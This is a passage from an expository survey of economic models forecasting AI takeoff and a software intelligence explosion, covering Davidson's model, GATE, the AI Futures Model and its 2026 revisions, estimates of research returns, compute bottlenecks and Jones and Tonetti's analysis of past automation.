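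When AI can automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, investors in the model "wake up" to its potential, and spending on training runs and research starts to grow faster. Davidson thought this spending had plenty of room to grow. AI that could do 20 percent of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while the world was spending about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on research into AI software.

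With Davidson's best-guess inputs, full automation arrives in about 2040. When the inputs vary at random within plausible ranges, the median date for full automation is 2045 and the median length of takeoff is 3.6 years. His own probabilities, conditional on full automation by 2100, are similar.

| Davidson's probability (2023) that takeoff takes | under 1 year | under 3 years | under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
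| Counting tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Counting tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if full automation needs only 10^31 FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff is shorter when measured over the whole economy because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI can do 20 percent of all tasks, it is already doing more than 20 percent of AI research, and progress is faster. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation, unless people chose to slow down.

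### Disputed assumptions about compute and spending

The bottom row of the table shows how strongly the forecast depends on the compute requirement, which nobody could test in 2023. The dates also depend on this requirement and on the assumed rates of progress. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. With updated values, the model's median date for full automation falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

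The model calculates the compute requirement for every share of tasks from just two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap. If a user thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson assumed, but the first 20 percent need no more than before, they have to raise the requirement for full automation to 10^39 FLOP and the gap to 10 million.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | FLOP required with Davidson's values | FLOP required after the change |
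|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

The user's new belief makes the easiest tasks about ten times easier, even though it was not about those tasks. Because investors start to react at 6 percent, the investment boom starts about two and a half years earlier. A different formula for the easy tasks removes this effect.

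Davidson also concluded that, for a given compute requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because partly capable systems have longer to help with research. This follows in the model if the gap is the only input that changes. But the cause of a slow takeoff could also affect other inputs. For example, if companies find AI hard to fit into their work, AI laboratories may too, and full automation could then come later.

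The spending rule is open to a similar objection, because Davidson did not derive it from the profits investors could expect. Investors in the model increase spending at rates he chose once AI reaches a threshold. They cannot anticipate the threshold and invest early, and they do not cut back if returns disappoint.

Davidson described his probabilities as "very much in flux" and not robust, but he defended some conclusions with arguments that do not depend on the model. He argued that AI progress was already fast and would probably get faster, so a takeoff of more than ten years would mean that full automation was extremely difficult. In the model, takeoff takes that long only if the compute requirement is at least 10^38 FLOP. However, a shortage of good training data for the harder tasks, followed by a fall in investment, could slow takeoff even at a much lower compute requirement, which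 weakens the argument. The model includes neither possibility.

### Investment and output in GATE

Epoch AI, whose staff had programmed the Full Takeoff Model for Davidson, published a model of its own two years later. *GATE* (2025) has the same basic links from compute to automation and from research to better chips and software. It replaces the spending rule with an optimal choice by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts in the interest of the whole population. The planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment so as to maximise the value of consumption over time, which growth economists usually write as

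∫ e^(−θt) · u(c) dt

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the benefit people get from it, and θ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The planner can invest in chips and data centres, in research on hardware and software, or in ordinary capital such as factories. The planner adds chips as long as the future consumption they make possible is worth more than the consumption given up today. In the basic version, the planner foresees the whole path of AI development, so investment can rise well before AI has automated much.

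A planner with such foresight would want to build an enormous stock of chips at once. GATE prevents this with adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive per unit than gradual expansion. These costs represent the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres quickly. Limits on energy, and on the heat that computers can release into the environment, constrain expansion further.

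The planner also has to divide compute between training and running AI. Training a larger model widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while running more copies of an existing model adds AI labour for tasks within that range. GATE offers two extreme cases for people whose tasks AI takes over, in which they all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

Output depends on labour tasks, capital and a fixed resource such as land. The planner reinvests part of any additional output in AI, so output and automation reinforce each other until scarce inputs slow them down. Davidson's model has this loop too. In the short run, with capital and technology fixed, even infinite cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, because tasks such as building a house still take materials and machines.

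In GATE, a planner chooses how much to invest based on public benefit, not company profit. Companies have less reason to invest than the planner does, because much of the benefit of a discovery they paid for goes to others. Epoch AI therefore offers an optional setting in which the planner undervalues research and invests too little. In another, the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and learns from experience, which tends to make investment more cautious. Epoch AI says it chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Users who want a realistic level of spending still have to decide how far companies fall short of the planner's choice.

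GATE has the user set the compute requirement, which is still disputed. It leaves out training data, treats all algorithmic progress as a single number, and has no productivity growth outside AI. With its median inputs, the model reaches full automation in 2034.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could measure progress towards automated research more directly than by comparing computers with brains. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had started to measure the systems' time horizons on software tasks. An AI system has a time horizon of one hour at 80 percent if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. Time horizons had grown exponentially, and forecasters could ask when they would be long enough for AI to replace programmers.

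In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. One model behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if there were 30 times as many of them, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs, the model gave an arrival date of January 2027 if growth in the time horizon kept accelerating and September 2028 if it stayed exponential.

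Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's creators, belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In December 2025 the group released a more elaborate, three-stage model called the AI Futures Model.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than its entire staff of human programmers. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute and then judge how long a horizon such an AI would need. Effective compute depends on the supply of chips, the number of researchers and how much AI helps them.

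Automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but somebody still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The forecasters call this skill research taste. The second stage automates it and ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher in taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The stage is short if AI has good taste by the time it automates coding, or if taste improves quickly with further effective compute. It is longer if a shortage of chips for experiments keeps faster coding from speeding up research.

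In the third stage, AI does all the research on its successors. The model tracks the AI's general abilities through two more milestones. A "top-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional.

Only part of this is growth economics.

| Part of the AI Futures Model | Basis |
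|---|---|
| How research effort raises software efficiency as ideas get harder to find | Growth equation |
| Future supply of chips and researchers | Projected trends |
| How coding ability rises with effective compute | Extrapolated METR benchmark |
| Time horizon that an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| How fast research taste improves | Past speed of AI progress through the human range on other measures |
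| How ability in AI research translates into other abilities | Rough judgement |

The speed of the third stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters measure this with b, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7, so ten doublings take only 3.2 times as long as the first. In the newer model, with Lifland's median inputs, b is 1.2, and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. The two values are not quite comparable, because the newer one counts only gains in taste, not the better coding and additional chips that also speed up takeoff. Lifland was very uncertain about b, which was below 1 in 38 percent of his simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent.

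The newer model also predicted a later start to takeoff. With Lifland's median inputs, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years after the older model's earliest date. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. In the older model, AI that doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, which amounts to using Romer's equation, with β = 0, in place of Jones's. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption, and a programming error further exaggerated the early speedup. Three other changes each added about a year. The group lowered its projections for chips and staff, revised inputs such as the growth of the time horizon, and accounted for the chips that experiments need.

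Since so many inputs rest on judgement, the forecasters adjust the results by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo considered the model the best of its kind, but trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts.

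### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts changed several times in the following year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly with new AI systems, and both men now thought the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

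In August the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, because it is unclear what horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so that

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

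where u is the uplift today and U the uplift from an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or the spring of 2028. The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff had put it at 4 on average in an April survey, and with that value only 13 months remain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, gives 44 months.

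Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that they might have favoured values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple version before he set his inputs for uplift.

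The August version also changed the takeoff forecast to account for a company having to train a new model before better software can raise its AI's abilities. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as does Ord's argument about the minimum length of a round of improvement.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the group's original scenario and estimated in February that measurable progress was running, on average, at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, with newer data, the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The average combines very different measures, from benchmark scores to company revenue, and the speedup of AI research was much further behind schedule than the rest.

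In November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speedup of this size by November below 4 percent. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

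To get new dates from the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the November speedup of 1.7. In these, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because simulations that match both figures typically show slower growth. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further acceleration from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Selecting simulations this way is reasonable if only the model's inputs were wrong, but it does not correct errors in the model's structure, which all the simulations share. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations for the failure and reached no firm conclusion.

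In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the model's last stage. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but the further step to AI that surpasses experts in every field is an assumption of the model. People who expect slow progress mostly dispute this step, for example because AI developers may lack data from fields outside AI research, so faster progress at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds.

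Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, just as the planner in GATE would shift investment to where it is most productive. By his calculation, doubling the chips for experiments relative to their previous trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI assistance stayed the same. If Anthropic did this, the speedup due to AI is smaller than 1.7, and the selected simulations start from too high a value.

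Other reactions were closer to the group's forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He argued that research had roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of chips, but that such a shortage could still slow it later.

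## Measuring whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Whether AI research can keep accelerating without more chips depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so economists and forecasters estimate it from periods when people did the research. They disagree about how far those estimates apply to automated research.

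### Estimates from past progress

When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the steady-growth formula from Jones's equation gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Suppose the efficiency of some type of AI doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling of research effort, so r is 2. We can estimate only the ratio λ/β from these data, because λ = 1 with β = 0.5 would fit them as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25.

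Researchers usually measure software efficiency by how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls. Research effort is harder to measure. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho counted the people who published papers in a field in a 2024 study for Epoch AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports the study's median estimate of r for computer vision as 1.4. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so an r of 1.4 means that research effort doubled about every 12.6 months.

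In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill used counts of papers to produce estimates for language models as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their results with earlier ones.

| Field | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
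| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also had central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures are above 1, but only some of the fields resemble current AI research. The chess programs did not use deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than computing power.

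Eth and Davidson made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they consider its assumptions questionable. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They chose a range mostly above the computer vision estimate because that estimate leaves out new abilities and improvements made after a model's initial training, each of which might double r.

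The two ends of the plausible range for r imply very different rates of progress. Suppose that AI has just taken over all research and software efficiency doubles in the first month. With λ = 1, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r = 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r = 0.7. Progress slows in the second case, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the recent annual improvement in leading AI systems from hardware and software combined.

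### Adjustments for automated research

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it for differences between past research and a software intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

| Reason for the adjustment | r after the adjustment |
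|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training makes AI more able as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress has already used up some of the best ideas | 1.2 |

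Some of these steps are based on data. For the adjustment to 1.7, Davidson and Houlden compared Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with an OpenAI estimate of 16 months. OpenAI had held performance fixed, which excludes gains that appear only at larger scales. Other steps are closer to guesses. To account for greater ability, Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 2, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, the final value would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down.

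They also estimated r by counting only improvements in how efficiently AI runs, not gains in its ability. This gave a range of 1 to 2, which they took as a sign that r could exceed 1 even on this narrower measure. However, the estimate omits the last three adjustments in the table. If those apply here too, the range falls to about 0.3 to 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6 in their simulations. They hold the stock of chips fixed and let r fall to zero as software approaches its limits. They place those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. They assume this AI supplies the equivalent of 30 copies of every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast. In their median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. The simulations give a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress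 would happen in one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

This 60 percent depends heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would need six years of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress. At eight times the recent pace, this takes nine months even if progress never accelerates again. They separately estimate a 60 percent or so chance that progress would accelerate after the initial speedup, but that acceleration could be slight. With r at 1.2 and median values for the other inputs, each early doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before.

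The initial speedup is harder to check against historical data than r. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate partly on a survey of five researchers, who estimated that this AI would speed up overall progress by anywhere from twofold to twentyfold. A simple growth model gave a 15-fold speedup of software progress, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI may already have made the easiest improvements.

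### Can research labour replace computing power?

A company that automates its researchers gains much more labour but no extra chips for experiments. If experiments limit progress, the additional labour soon stops helping. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power at AI laboratories. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

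A company that minimises its costs will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimate how strongly the laboratories responded:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is computing power for research, L the number of employees, w their average wage and p the price of computing power. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so when computing power halved in price relative to wages, the laboratories used about six times as much of it per employee. This would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

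But experiments may have to grow along with the models that companies sell, because a test on a small model may no longer tell researchers much about how to build a very large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, calculated by dividing its research computing by its training computing. They estimated σ at −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

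The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, computing power became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing power as its price fell, which one would expect if it can replace labour. They also spent a growing share on experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that labour could not easily replace them.

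This matters because σ determines which condition a software intelligence explosion has to meet.

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × labour's share of research input above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion. The middle case also makes an explosion much harder. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input, which leaves one third for labour and lowers their r for language models from 1.9 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter to account for fixed computing power. They argued that the number of frontier-sized experiments had not grown in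 the past either, since each experiment needed more computing power as models grew.

Researchers can sometimes learn about large models from small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to remove the limit, because a one-time gain would not be enough.

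Neither estimate of σ has good data behind it. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the laboratories used for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI's research computing was one third of its training computing in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

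### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. He points out that, under the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

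Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. As AI technology A improves, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, an explosion requires both

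efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he assumes to be below 1.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI produces enormous amounts of work on the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If capability improves quickly but efficiency does not, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them.

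Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though AI never automates every task. Aghion and colleagues found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year leads only to steady growth, but in Tadepalli's model that fraction rises as AI progress speeds up.

To estimate the efficiency condition, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by growth in research staff, as earlier studies did to estimate r. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth and gives the first half the weight, because the cost of running AI determines how much AI labour a company can afford.

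| What the estimate measures | Growth rate per year | Weight | Ratio if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on a science test, excluding cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of the model | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

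These are continuous growth rates, so the weighted average of 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is therefore

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The condition holds, but it would fail if Tadepalli had overestimated efficiency growth by just over 7 percent. The lowest estimate in the table especially weakens the case for an explosion. It comes from a study that retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. The study found that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scales, and only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Developers with a fixed stock of chips may find few further scale-dependent gains, and Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate from 3 to 1.7 for this reason.

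Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon makes it possible to automate about 60 percent of the remaining research work. Using GATE's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, he gets a capability ratio of about 3.5, far above the threshold.

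The capability estimate depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli fits the distribution of task lengths to the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours. If he instead includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability ratio falls to about 1.4, still above 1.

Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. That 49 percent is the share of draws that explode when the inputs come from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he considers the data too noisy for a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower ratio in 80 percent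 of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised. He also represents AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore does not cover an explosion that depends on superhuman research taste, as in the AI Futures Model.

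Two other papers from 2026 consider which research tasks AI can do. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty model AI research as apple picking, where AI can reach apples only up to a certain height. They assume AI labour is plentiful, which leaves out Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Cunningham and eight co-authors distinguish capability from efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to Tadepalli, they focus on measuring how research as a whole responds to each, while he derives the responses from a model of individual tasks. His approach needs more assumptions but can make better use of historical data. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine authors explain that the organisation needs to forecast whether AI capabilities will grow faster so that it can assess risk.

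### The length of an improvement cycle

Even a precise estimate of r would not fully determine the course of an explosion, because the same r can go with different exponents on A in the software equation. Ord works with this exponent, 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 + β(r − 1) when r stands for λ/β. At r = 1.2, the exponent is 1.05 if β is 0.25, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and 1.2 if β is 1. From the same initial growth rate, A takes four times as long to reach infinity when β is 0.25 as when β is 1.

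In Ord's model of improvement in rounds, even growth that outpaces every exponential reaches a singularity only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. AI could then become infinitely capable within that time, even if every round added the same small amount.

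Since real rounds probably have a minimum length, Ord finds it plausible that growth would settle into a faster exponential before levelling off. He recommends that AI companies track how long their rounds take, especially the initial training of models and the reinforcement learning that follows. Estimates of r do not include this information.

Ord's analysis also limits what measurements of r can show. Suppose AI ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continues, ability grows ever faster but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole path of growth, and data cover only a small part of it. Ord considers an r above 1 over some period to be limited evidence for an explosion, especially when estimates are noisy and close to 1. Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency ratio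 is both, at 1.07 with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Ord concludes that time horizons are probably unsuitable for detecting an intelligence explosion. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI did every task of the kind METR tests without error, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. The same problem affects Tadepalli's capability estimate, because research may require skills that METR's tasks do not test.

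### Disputes over data and experiments

Most estimates of r depend on a poor measure of research effort. Counts of papers on language models leave out useful work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to earlier work in computer vision. Counts of staff at AI companies leave out academic research. If the research that companies draw on has grown more slowly than the companies themselves, r is higher than the usual estimate.

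The choice of how to measure research input can change r a lot. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by about 23 percent a year, far more slowly than staff at the leading laboratories. Dividing the same efficiency growth of 0.92 by this slower rate gives an r above 4 instead of 1.07. Ho and Whitfill tried a measure that adds computing power for experiments to the laboratories' staff. It grows at a rate of about 1.15, which lowers r to 0.8.

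Another problem is that the measurements cover different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, the cost of running AI between April 2024 and November 2025, and the other three forms of efficiency over about a decade. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that both were steady throughout.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so with enough AI researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

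Given these weaknesses, critics could object that elaborate simulations make crude guesses look precise. Davidson and Houlden largely accept this objection. They say "garbage in, garbage out" applies to their own model and advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously. They defend only the broad conclusion that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been, and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They found much the same result when they added the time needed to retrain models and when they let automation increase gradually. These checks test the model's structure but reuse many of the same uncertain inputs.

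Davidson and Houlden also considered the objection that they should have drawn β at random instead of r, since β is the more basic quantity. They replied that historical data are more informative about r, and that better inputs would matter more than a more sophisticated method.

Tadepalli similarly describes his data as weak and pieced together from different sources, but he defends the simulation because it shows which measurement would be most useful. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. Better data on capability are also possible in principle. Anthropic has divided its research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only overall figures.

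Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improves AI software. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace computing power. Other experiments could separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms, or test whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Testing improvements at the scale of the largest models would require as much computing power as training such a model, which only a few companies can afford.

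## Bottlenecks and the dispute over how fast growth can rise

AI software that improves itself quickly would not necessarily make the whole economy grow quickly, because people also need houses, hospital care and electricity. Aghion and colleagues warned that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Two 2026 working papers quantify the problem and reach very different conclusions. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, find that US growth would reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. Davidson and colleagues, whose model links software research to the rest of the economy, simulate a singularity within six years.

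### What automation contributed to past growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a fixed set of tasks that either machines or people can do. Every task is a weak link, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 in their main calculations. They study how much automation has contributed to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.

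In their model, a firm hands a task to machines at the moment when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task faster than people would have. This gives

TFP growth = b + s · (m − h)

where m is the rate at which machines get better at their tasks, h the rate at which people get better at theirs, and s capital's share of income. The remaining term, b, is h plus growth from other sources, such as better products.

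No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list, for each industry, at least 100 tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year.

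An automation rate that high implies that people barely improved at individual tasks, if at all. At σ = 0.3, concentrating labour on fewer tasks raises its productivity by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, times the automation rate, which is 2.4 percent a year. Labour's productivity rose by only 2.3 percent a year on the measure Jones and Tonetti use, so b was at most about −0.1 percent. All of TFP growth must then have come from the faster improvement of machines, and m must have exceeded h by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

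These limits on b and m − h assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines.

They also calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Machines would have produced more and more of what was already plentiful, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

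The results for private business depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between m and h shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines drove growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but that would not reveal a bias that all the answers share. The headline figure has also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

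### Two simulations of future growth

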